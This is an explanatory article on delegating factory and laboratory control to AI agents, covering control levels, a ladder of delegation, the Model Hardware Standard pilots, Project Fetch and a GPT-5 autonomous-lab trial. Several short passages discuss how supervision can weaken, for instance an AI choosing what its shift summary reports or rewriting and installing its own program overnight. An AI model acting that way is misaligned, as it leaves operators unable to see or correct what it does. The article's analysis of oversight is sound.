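# Could a Highly Capable AI Run a Factory or Laboratory?

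## What it means to hand a factory or laboratory to an AI

Factories and laboratories have used automatic control for decades, and most movements in a modern plant happen without a person commanding each one. People still make many of the decisions around those movements, such as what temperature a process should run at, which order goes first, and what to do when a reading looks wrong. Handing a factory or laboratory to an AI means delegating some or all of those decisions to an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. These might be a search engine and a spreadsheet in an office, but in a plant they include tools that move machines. Delegation means giving the agent authority over a class of decisions without a person approving each one.

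Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions: whether the AI can decide well, whether the machines can carry out its decisions, and whether anyone can stop a bad decision in time. These questions can easily have different answers. An AI might choose the right temperature for a tank but fail to reach it because the steam valve is stuck. It might also choose the wrong temperature in a plant whose safety equipment prevents any harm.

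### The levels of a plant

Engineers usually describe a plant as a stack of levels, commonly based on ISA-95, a standard for connecting business software to control equipment. *Beyond the Pyramid*, by Brandl and Johnsson, explains that the standard sorts activities by time horizon, from microseconds or milliseconds up to weeks, and does not specify which system or person performs them. An AI could therefore take over work at any level without changing how the levels are defined.

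In a paint factory, for example, workers might fill a heated mixing tank with resin, which has to stay at 70 °C while a paddle stirs it for three hours. The lowest level of this system is the resin and what physically happens to it. The next level is the sensors and actuators, which don't make decisions. A sensor turns a physical property into a signal, and the tank has two, a temperature probe and a level gauge. An actuator turns a signal into a physical change. The tank's actuators are the steam valve, the stirrer motor and the pump.

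The probe and the valve connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs one program over and over. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), describes the cycle, known as a control loop: the controller takes in a measurement, compares it with a target called the set point, and sends a command to the actuator. (Operational technology is the general name for computers and networks that run physical equipment.) Many controllers compute the command with a rule called PID, for proportional-integral-derivative:

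u = K₁ × e + K₂ × (e added up over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap between 70 °C and the measured temperature, and u is how far the valve opens. If K₁ is 5 percent of the valve's travel per degree, the first term contributes 20 percent at a reading of 66 °C. The second term removes small gaps that persist, and the third damps overshoot. An engineer picks the three constants when setting up the tank, and the PLC applies them from then on. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* gives the response time at this level as a fraction of a second. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, which is a good reason not to have a person operate the valve.

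Loops can also be nested. An outer loop controlling the resin's temperature might set the target for an inner loop controlling the steam flow. Cycle times can range from milliseconds to minutes.

The supervisory screens sit above the controller. An operator in a control room sees the tank's temperature as a moving line, gets an alarm if it leaves its allowed range, and can change the set point, for example from 70 to 68. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field equipment at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. A human makes the decisions at this level, over minutes or hours, and much of the time decides to change nothing.

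Production scheduling covers which batch goes into the tank next, when to clean it, and whether a finished batch passes its quality test. Planners and shift supervisors make these choices with the help of software, over anything from seconds to days. At the level above, business planning, managers decide over days to months how much paint to make this quarter, how much resin to buy, and whether to pay for a second tank. According to the OPC Foundation, "real time" in scheduling means a few seconds after something happens on the floor, while in business planning it means the same day or a few hours after the shift ends.

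(The level numbers are a trap for anyone reading further. The PLC belongs to level 2 in ISA-95 as the OPC Foundation presents it, and to level 1 in a similar scheme called the Purdue model.)

Different kinds of AI already operate at different levels of this map. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They place predictive machine-learning models mostly in the operational levels, where they detect anomalies or forecast wear. Large language models, the general-purpose systems that most current AI agents use, typically stay in the business networks. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of a control process, and that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety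 decisions. An AI agent in charge of the tank would therefore probably act from a higher level, changing 70 to 68 and leaving the PLC to work the valve.

### Fixed automation and delegated judgement

Everything the PLC does is fixed automation, meaning it repeats a program. The program can respond to changes that someone foresaw, such as cold mornings. The tank then loses heat faster, the gap between its actual and target temperatures grows, and the valve opens further with no one involved.

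Now suppose that resin cakes onto the temperature probe, so that it reads 60 °C when the tank is at 75 °C. The PLC computes a gap of ten degrees and opens the valve. An experienced operator might notice that the tank is using far too much steam for a reading of 60 °C, check a second thermometer, and shut the steam off. An interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever command arrives, might do so first. The operator would be judging that the measurement was wrong and that the program no longer fitted the situation. Delegating judgement to an AI means giving it authority over cases like this one.

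The distinction explains why a dark factory, a plant or line that runs with no workers on the floor, is not yet a factory run by an AI. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing results are mostly in high-volume, low-variety work. A machining cell that makes the same part for weeks can run overnight with robot loaders, automatic gauging and tool-wear monitoring, but the arrangement is fragile when the product mix changes or a fixture drifts out of tolerance. Such a cell needs little judgement overnight because engineers did the thinking beforehand and the day shift deals with whatever went wrong.

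A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or plant that is continually updated with live data. Even a sophisticated twin does not by itself mean that an AI runs the plant. Singh reports that many installed twins are really "digital shadows", dashboards that display data from the equipment but cannot control it, so a person has to read them.

Conversely, an AI could direct a plant full of workers if it chose the schedule, the set points and the response to each fault, and people carried out its instructions. The number of people on the floor is separate from how much judgement the AI exercises, and photographs of unlit production lines are evidence only about the number of people.

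In practice, a program with enough rules to cover a great many exceptions is hard to distinguish from judgement. A workable test is what the system does in a case nobody wrote a rule for. By that test, much of what vendors sell as agents may still be fixed automation with a language model in one of the steps. The review *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found that industrial applications were still at an early stage and often depended on predefined workflows.

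The same distinction applies to laboratories. A robot that pipettes a list of samples is automated equipment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for a system that also selects the experiments and interprets each result to inform the next choice.

### A ladder of delegation

An AI's owner can allow it to do less than it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, then choose how much of that to permit. The paper compares this to employment, where a person may be able to do a job and still need a signature before starting.

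For the tank, permission could come in five steps.

| Rung | What the AI does at the tank | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends lowering the set point from 70 to 68 °C | Decides, and makes the change |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the change and sends it once the operator agrees | Approves each action |
| Acts within limits | Moves the set point freely between 65 and 75 °C | Sets the limits, watches, can stop it |
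| Acts and reports | Runs whole batches within the limits and sends a summary after the shift | Reads the summary |
| Sets its own limits | Concludes that 80 °C is acceptable and goes there | Sets the goal, at most |

The range from 65 to 75 °C is an operating envelope, the set of values within which the AI may act. A real envelope would also cover quantities, speeds and combinations of values.

Writing about supervision often distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before it happens, as on the second rung, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can stop it, as on the third. Some designs fall in between. *We keep talking about AI agents*, a VentureBeat article, quotes a ten-level scale of automation on which level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto" before the computer acts. The action goes ahead if the person doesn't respond,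 so an operator who is busy with another alarm has in effect approved it. At level 9, the computer informs the human only if it decides to. A plant on the fourth rung could end up with that arrangement unintentionally if the AI chose what went into the summary.

*IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a greenhouse climate-control platform whose first two levels illustrate the bottom of the ladder. At the first level, the system only raises alerts. At the second, it might suggest lowering the night temperature by 1.5 °C, state a confidence of 76 percent and cite 23 comparable growing cycles. The grower can then accept, dismiss or schedule the change, or ask for an explanation. Whether such a system belongs on the ladder's first rung or its second depends on whether the accept button also sends the command.

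The choice of rung depends heavily on whether actions can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI that commits changes to a store of source code, where a person can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to a chemical process, where nobody can undo the effects. They describe two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately keeps one rung below what each could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole task unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because a careless repair can corrupt data downstream. The second helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Neither system moves a machine, so the two cases show how one large operator thinks about permission but are weak evidence of how well an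 AI would run a process.

At the highest level of that company's scale, nicknamed "mind off", people no longer supervise or intervene, but they still write the policies and boundaries before operation begins. The fifth rung in the table goes beyond that level. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lowest three of their five levels.

A rung applies to a class of decisions, not necessarily to a whole plant. The paint factory could let an AI reorder the cleaning schedule and report afterwards, but only let it advise on steam. The question "Is an AI running this factory?" is therefore usually too broad to have an answer.

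### Continuous processes, discrete assembly and experiments

Giving an AI the same degree of control carries different risks in different kinds of production. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Manufacturing Profile* divides manufacturing into process and discrete industries. Process industries run either continuously, as in a refinery or a distillation column, or in batches with a start and an end, as in a mixing tank or much food production. Discrete industries perform a series of operations on separate items, as in electronics assembly or machining.

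In a continuous process, the material keeps flowing and reacting while people work out what is wrong. Stopping the process also carries risks; if the paint factory cuts the steam at the wrong moment, the resin may thicken in the pipes. Errors tend to start as a slow drift in temperature or concentration, and may stay invisible until they are large. *Automation strategies should be shaped according to sectors*, published in Packaging World, reports that profit in these industries depends on fractional improvements in operating quality and energy efficiency. This gives an owner a reason to let an optimising AI push the plant closer to its limits.

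Discrete assembly is easier to interrupt, since a line can usually halt with each part left where it was. Its typical failures are a jam, a dropped component or a wrong setting that repeats. One misplaced solder joint is trivial, but the same error repeated ten thousand times is expensive. The steps also depend on one another physically. Ren and colleagues count this among the main obstacles for current agents, which struggle to track such dependencies and so let a local error spread down the line.

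Errors can be harder to recognize in a laboratory than in a factory. A factory can compare its product with a specification, but a laboratory runs experiments because nobody knows the results, so an odd reading may be a discovery or the effect of a dirty probe. If the AI mistakes the effect of a dirty probe for a discovery, the error enters the record and influences later experiments. King, who is optimistic about the field, lists automated error among its dangers, along with the direct connection of scientific reasoning to hazardous physical actions. He also points out that laboratories have an advantage over business and warfare, because nature may be hard to interpret but there is no adversary trying to deceive the AI. Many experiments are also small, so a failed one often wastes only a sample and an afternoon, but even a small failure can be dangerous if the sample is toxic or infectious.

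### What has to hold before an owner moves up the ladder

Seven conditions determine whether an owner can sensibly give an AI more authority over the tank, or over a plant or laboratory built from hundreds of such units. The first two concern carrying out decisions, and the other five concern making good decisions, stopping bad ones and paying for all of this.

- A working command path: the AI's decision to go to 68 °C reaches the right controller, in a form it accepts, and a true measurement comes back.
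- Adequate physical skill: the equipment can do what the decision requires, including awkward jobs such as scraping resin off a probe.
- Rare enough errors: the AI goes wrong seldom enough for the length of time it runs alone and for the damage that one mistake can do.
- Safety systems that hold: something independent of the AI keeps the tank from overheating even when every command is wrong.
- Useful supervision: the person who watches can notice a problem, understand it and act before the resin is ruined or someone gets hurt.
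- Trustworthy motives: neither the AI nor anyone giving it instructions is trying to cause harm or get around the limits.
- Economics that do not erode the rest: the savings from delegation do not come from removing the operator, the spare thermometer and the maintenance visit on which the other six conditions depend.

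## How an AI's decision becomes a machine's action

A language model produces only text, so an AI agent's decision to cool the paint factory's tank from 70 to 68 °C does not by itself change the temperature. Several pieces of software and hardware have to relay the decision before the steam valve moves, and the agent can't determine the result until it receives a measurement.

### From text to valve

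The model outputs its decision as a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as "set temperature, tank 3, 68". The program that runs the model, called a harness, detects this text and starts the matching tool. The tool sends the request to a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a particular device. The driver converts the request into a form that the tank's programmable logic controller (PLC) accepts, and the PLC stores 68 as its new set point.

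The ordinary control loop then takes over. The gap e is now 68 − 70, or −2 degrees. With K₁ still at 5 percent per degree, the first term closes the valve by 10 percent. Less steam flows, the resin cools over several minutes, and the signal from the temperature probe changes. When the agent next asks for the temperature, the driver fetches the value from the PLC and the harness adds it to the model's text, perhaps as "69.1 °C". Unless someone has installed a camera, the agent can observe the process only through numbers like this.

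Any of these links can fail. The model might name the wrong tank. If a network fault loses the reply, the harness might send the command again, which is harmless for "set to 68" but could ruin a batch if the command was "add 50 litres of resin". The PLC might be in manual mode because a technician is working on the valve, so the new set point would have no effect.

Errors on the way back from the machine to the agent are easier to miss. An agent that reads back the set point and gets 68 has learned only that the PLC stored a number. To find out about the resin, it has to read the probe, which may give a wrong reading if resin has caked on it. Measuring can also have side effects. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai, points out that a command labelled "read" might start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen.

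### Why the model stays out of the fast loop

Some equipment must receive messages within milliseconds. According to Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions*, a support page for a robot arm, the computer must keep requesting position readings while the arm is active. If the computer or any motor controller sends nothing for more than 16 milliseconds, the safety system shuts the arm down. A language model that took two seconds to answer would take 125 times as long as the limit allows, and a model ten times faster would still be far too slow. Its response time would also vary with the length of its reasoning and the state of the network, but the arm needs every message on time.

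Late corrections can be worse than none. Suppose an arm sways from side to side once every four seconds, and each correction arrives two seconds late. The model calculates a push to the right when the arm is on the left, but the push arrives when the arm is on the right and drives it further out. The sway grows, even though each correction would have been correct two seconds earlier.

The usual solution is to leave the fast loop to a simpler controller and have the AI work above it. The AI can set targets, as it does when it changes 70 to 68. It can also write a program that reads the sensors and commands the actuators at full speed without waiting for the model. (Training a small neural network to react within milliseconds is another option, which belongs to robot learning.)

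Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example of the second approach. Claude nudged a laser, used a camera to see how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out how each adjustment affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without Claude reasoning between steps.

Speed is a weaker reason to use a PLC when the process is slow. A tank of resin takes minutes to change temperature, so a model could probably hold it near 70 °C by adjusting the valve directly every ten seconds. The PLC would still be the better choice, because it responds the same way every time and keeps working when the network is down.

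### The Model Hardware Standard

Much of the work is writing the driver, the software that sends commands to the machine. Wierenga, Golas and colleagues (2023) noted in *PyLabRobot* that liquid-handling robots, which do a laboratory's pipetting, often have proprietary interfaces that work with only one type of robot and one operating system. A laboratory that wants its robot, camera and plate reader to work together has to pay someone to write software to connect them, which Anthropic says usually takes weeks or months.

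On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to physical equipment. Only selected laboratories and manufacturers have access to the preview. MHS began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It has three main parts.

The first is a standard driver with a small set of commands. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces each device on the network in a common format, so agents and other devices can find it.

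The second is a reference file that the agent reads to learn what a device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Some of this information, such as the weight of a robot arm, matters for moving the device safely but never appears in its code. A user writes these facts into the driver in ordinary language or answers an agent's questions about the set-up, and the driver uses them to generate the file. In an example from The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a vendor uses the file to set an operating envelope that restricts the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

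The third part is the route the agent uses to send commands. One option is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting AI applications to software tools and data. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) describes MHS as built on MCP. That is slightly misleading, since Anthropic lists MCP as one of three routes, alongside typed commands and code files. Code files matter for speed because they let devices carry out a long sequence without consulting the model at each step. MHS also works with models from other companies.

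Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments. *Model Hardware Standard*, noze's technical summary of the preview, dates SiLA 2 to 2018, and elmerdata.ai also mentions OPC UA LADS, from January 2024. Those standards serve workflow software that chooses among actions fixed before the run. The new element in MHS is a device description, including limits, that a language model can read and act on during the run. Nobody has published a comparison, so it is unknown whether this works better than adding a model to the older standards.

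MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that has no programming interface. That rules out a hand-turned valve, and probably many older machines with only a front panel, until someone fits a controller or the manufacturer builds a driver. MHS also doesn't improve the agent's understanding of physics, and Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the end of August, noze found no public text of the standard, no test suite for checking whether a driver complies, and no written security model. Robot makers such as Doosan and Universal Robots are testing MHS or plan to support it, but the partners' accounts of early projects all come from laboratories or test benches, not production lines.

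### Relocking a laser at QuEra

The pilot with the best numbers comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency, and a feedback loop that reacts within microseconds "locks" it there. A large enough disturbance breaks the lock and stops the machine. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that recovery is hard because the laser can settle stably at a nearby wrong frequency and look locked. To recover, the operator has to sweep a coarse control far enough to escape the wrong setting, ease off to catch the right one, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference.

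QuEra gave this problem to Claude on a testbed with about $0.7 million of hardware. According to noze, four fresh instances of Claude worked in a cycle. The first proposed an improvement, the second wrote it into the recovery script, the third ran the script on the live laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran unattended overnight for hundreds of passes. An earlier handwritten script had copied a person's steps in order. Claude turned those steps into a decision tree that reads the instruments first and then adjusts only the controls relevant to the fault.

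The team then tested the finished script on seven types of deliberately induced fault, with 100 timed trials of each. The script returned the laser to the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials, matching the 99.3 percent that Anthropic reports. Recovery took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a human expert. According to QuEra, all five failures stemmed from the same condition of the rig, and the script did not report success in any of them. The laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically every time. These unplanned faults are a more realistic test, but 43 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent.

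The earlier script's success rate is less certain. noze and elmerdata.ai both report that it worked about 58 percent of the time and took around 150 seconds per attempt, but neither gives the number of attempts or the mix of faults. QuEra's own post and press release give no success rate for it. QuEra's press release (2026) says four specialists spent two to three weeks on the earlier script, while the version Anthropic published says several months. The new script is clearly much better, but its 99.3 percent success rate may not be directly comparable with the 58 percent reported for the old one.

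QuEra next asked Claude to improve the lock, which depends on twelve interacting constants of the same kind as the tank's K₁, K₂ and K₃. Claude tried thousands of settings, and the system detected and reversed every one that broke the lock. Claude was trying to reduce an error signal, which noze reports fell from 15.7 millivolts with a specialist's tuning to 1.55 with Claude's. An optimiser's own target score is a weak guide to real quality, so the team also had the specialist retune the laser from scratch and compared both results on an instrument that Claude could not influence. The two were indistinguishable across most of the range, but the specialist's version had a hidden resonance near 220 kHz, which Claude's settings suppressed roughly a thousandfold. The unattended lock had dropped 1.6 times an hour before the work, and afterwards it did not drop once in about 19 hours.

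Engineers still set the scope and reviewed each step, and more than once the laser specialist stopped Claude from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. It often paused to ask permission for actions it judged slightly risky, and some experiments waited until morning because nobody was there at night to respond.

### Pipettes, plates and microscopes

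The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS for a routine protein measurement involving a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for two liquids, judged by how closely each transfer matched an expert's. It chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a viscous protein solution, and Genentech's specialists considered both speeds reasonable. The typical error was about eleven times larger for the protein solution than for water, according to the figures in noze, which doesn't give the number of trials.

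The protein solution also produced the pilot's most informative failure. Bubbles formed in a well (one of the small cups in a plate) and triggered an error. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that Claude had mistaken the errors for software failures, for which retrying is often sensible. Every link in the command path had worked, but Claude's decision to retry was a mistake. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run.

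At Carnegie Mellon University, the equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The robot arm received commands through files placed in a folder, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only an on-screen window. The team had software operate that window, which shows that MHS can control at least some equipment without a programming interface. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation. This supports the "hours" part of Anthropic's claim that MHS cuts integration to "hours or minutes".

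The Carnegie Mellon team also introduced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is the only published safety test among the pilots, and six cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The team chose faults that a check can recognize before work starts, unlike the bubbles at Genentech, which appeared during the work.

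Janelia's pilot was mainly about connecting equipment. One microscope had needed seven programs from different vendors, which had to be started in a fixed order. The researchers replaced these with a single record of the whole rig's state, held in shared memory, which any device or program can read. Adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes. The accounts of the pilot report no trials of an agent's decisions, so it is evidence only about how commands reach the equipment.

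Tetsuwan Scientific, which builds automated biology laboratories, connected MHS to its own platform for a DNA test on creek water. A camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system found a centrifuge that could remove them. In Tetsuwan's account, a person prompted by a message then carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. Anthropic's account omits this, according to elmerdata.ai, which compared the two. In a separate project, Tetsuwan measured 9,143 pipetted doses to build a model of pipetting precision. The model's predictions were about 12 percent more accurate than the manufacturer's specification. The new model did better in 33 of 45 comparisons according to one account and 31 according to the other. About a third of the variation the team had measured came from evaporation at the edges of the plates.

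### Whether the agent leaves a script behind

noze sees one pattern in all the pilots, which is that the agent produces a fixed program and then leaves. This is true of QuEra's relocking. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* also reports that Claude did not stay in control of the laser once the program was finished. It is true of Anthropic's laser alignment as well.

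In several pilots, the AI stays involved while the work is under way. At QuEra, the AI still chooses each setting during tuning. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent was measuring how a response changes with dose, using a dye in place of a drug. It judged the first curve too poor a fit, discarded the plate, cut the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and reran the experiment without human input. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, says its MHS connector clears instrument errors during operation that previously would have needed a person to fix, although this is a vendor's description of its own product. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction as it runs and asks the researcher whether to stop it.

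At QuEra, Claude had authority during development, when it could try recoveries on the testbed within limits that engineers had set. It produced an ordinary program that the engineers could read, and could test 700 times before relying on it. In operation, the relocking system is fixed automation, and no AI has authority over the laser. The 99.3 percent figure therefore measures the program, and is little evidence of how often Claude would choose the right recovery if it had to handle each fault live.

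This arrangement is attractive to an owner because it provides much of the benefit of the AI's judgement without giving the AI standing control. It works best for faults that people can safely reproduce many times, which is easier with a laser than with a reactor. When something happens that the program doesn't cover, a person or an agent still has to step in, and someone has to approve the revised program. If an agent could rewrite the program and install it overnight, it would in effect control the machine, even though the machine only ever ran a fixed script.

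Carnegie Mellon's agent had authority during the experiment itself. An expert would probably have made the same choice, and the team had designed the workflow to allow it. But elmerdata.ai notes that the published account doesn't explain how the team decided which values the agent could change, how much material it could use, or when it had to ask. Limits in a driver don't settle these questions, because an agent can keep every instrument within its permitted range and still use up an irreplaceable sample.

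### Project Fetch

The MHS pilots mostly involve stationary equipment. Anthropic's Project Fetch tested Claude with a four-legged robot that walks around a room, and with a task that requires reacting to a moving object.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four for its first phase in August 2025. Both teams had a day to get a commercial robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with their own software, and finally without human steering. Only one team could use Claude (Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time).

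The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team followed wrong information online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. With only two teams and one day, the experiment can't show precisely how much Claude helped.

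A command that runs without feedback can go wrong. In one incident, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot carried out the command exactly, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

In the second phase, which Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, published in June, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands, so there was still a human in the loop, though not one who helped to solve the problem. The model attempted the programming tasks three times. On the four that both human teams had finished, the times were:

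| | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude (2025) | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (2026) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This is a large improvement in ten months, and Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics. The tasks, such as connecting to a camera and a laser scanner and detecting the ball, were early steps in the command path. None required low-level control, such as working out how the motors should move.

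Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program walked the robot behind the ball and lined it up, but did not control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. People steering by hand succeeded after some practice, because they could see the ball drift, connect the drift to their last push and adjust the next one. A program avoids the delay of waiting for a model, but it still has to account for how a light ball moves when nudged. The team with Claude wrote a program in 2025 that failed at the same point. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could too, given more time and supporting software.

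## Laboratories in which an AI chooses the experiments

In most of the Model Hardware Standard pilots, people chose the task and the AI worked out how to make the equipment perform it. In a self-driving laboratory, the software also chooses the next experiment.

### Design, make, test, analyse

Chemists often describe their work as a cycle of four stages. Suppose the chemists in the paint factory's laboratory want a resin that dries faster. They design an experiment by choosing, say, how much catalyst to add. Then they make the resin, test how long it takes to dry, and analyse the result to decide what to try next.

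Robots can already do much of the making and testing. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) argues that using the analysis to design the next experiment is harder to automate. A drying time of 40 minutes, for example, has to be interpreted in light of earlier results, the goal and the remaining budget.

Software has been choosing experiments in narrow fields for about twenty years. King describes two early robots from his own research, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes. It stored competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic, picked experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve screened possible drugs. It put less weight than Adam on explanations and more on searching efficiently for a good result. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories,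 which mostly search for the best value of something they can measure.

### How software picks the next experiment

Such a search can't test every mixture, because twenty ingredients at five possible amounts each give about 95 trillion. A common way to choose which to test is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untested mixture, the model gives a predicted result, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is larger the less the mixture resembles those already tested.

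The software then scores each candidate, often by its expected improvement (EI). This is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, b, counting any failure to beat it as zero. If the possible results follow a bell curve, the score is:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that the candidate beats b, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Suppose the best yield so far is 70 percent and there are two candidates:

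| | μ | σ | z | Φ(z) | φ(z) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture A, close to tested ones | 72 | 1 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.054 | 2.0 |
| Mixture B, unfamiliar | 68 | 10 | −0.2 | 0.421 | 0.391 | 3.1 |

The software tests B, although B will probably yield less than 70 percent, because B has a 42 percent chance of a gain that could be large, while A is almost certain to bring a small one. If B yields only 55 percent, the model lowers its predictions for similar mixtures, and the software probably tests A next. If B yields 81 percent, b becomes 81 and A is no longer worth testing.

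This rule is quick to compute, and anyone can check why it picked a mixture. But it only searches the ingredients and ranges that someone has listed, so it can't suggest a new ingredient. It also treats a yield of zero as a real chemical result, even if a blocked pipette caused it.

A language model can help with both problems. Its training included a great deal of chemistry, so its first guesses can be informed, and it can propose ingredients, read new papers and look for signs that a measurement failed. But unlike a Bayesian optimiser, it doesn't normally calculate σ for every candidate. It also isn't guaranteed to explore unfamiliar mixtures often enough, and it may choose differently if someone rewords the request. The two methods can also work together. Liu and colleagues mention a system called La Agente Óptima, in which an AI agent sets up and supervises a Bayesian optimiser.

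### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, published by Smith, Wong and colleagues in February 2026, describes a large trial in which a language model chose the experiments. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The reaction needs DNA that encodes the protein, a lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria, which supply the machinery for making the protein), and a mixture of salts, sugars, amino acids and other chemicals.

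The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can estimate how much of it a mixture has made. Each plate had 384 wells and tested 78 mixtures four times each, alongside controls and known amounts of the protein. GPT-5 designed the plates, the robots ran them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The team ran six rounds, numbered from 0.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
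| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had only its training to go on |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Ginkgo began stocking ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got a computer, the internet, fuller data and a paper describing the best existing recipe; staff improved the lysate and the DNA |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | The team chose among designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

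These rounds account for 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. Over the whole six-month project, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 cost of the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues. The titre, the amount of protein per litre, rose 27 percent, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams.

GPT-5's contribution to this is less clear. The cost of a litre of reaction, which is the cost per gram of protein multiplied by the titre, fell by about $390, from $1,676 to about $1,283. Only about $64 of that saving came from the chemicals, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Most of the rest came from using less lysate and DNA, and Ginkgo's protocol had fixed both amounts below the old recipe's before GPT-5 chose anything. GPT-5's main achievement was probably to find mixtures that made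 more protein with less lysate and DNA, which matters because those two ingredients dominate the cost.

Even the higher titre had several possible causes. The largest increase came in round 3. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the computer, the web browser and the papers that GPT-5 received in that round, but the better lysate and DNA arrived at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects. The team also used published figures for the old recipe instead of running it alongside the new ones. They didn't compare GPT-5 with a Bayesian optimiser either, and a simpler method might also have found a good recipe in 29,527 attempts.

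GPT-5's suggested ingredients are better evidence of what a language model adds. Before it received the paper by Olsen and colleagues, GPT-5 identified one group of expensive ingredients that dominated the cost of the chemicals, and proposed cheaper precursors. Several of these precursors were central to the recipe in that paper. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additions in total, and several appear in the best mixtures, although most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

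The robots ran the search in 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, but the headline figure of $422 comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The mixture with the lowest cost in tubes made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a plate. Another made 2.77 in a tube and 0.78 in a plate. An AI that optimised only for the plate result would have ranked the second mixture above the first, although the first did better in tubes.

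### What the format check caught, and what people did

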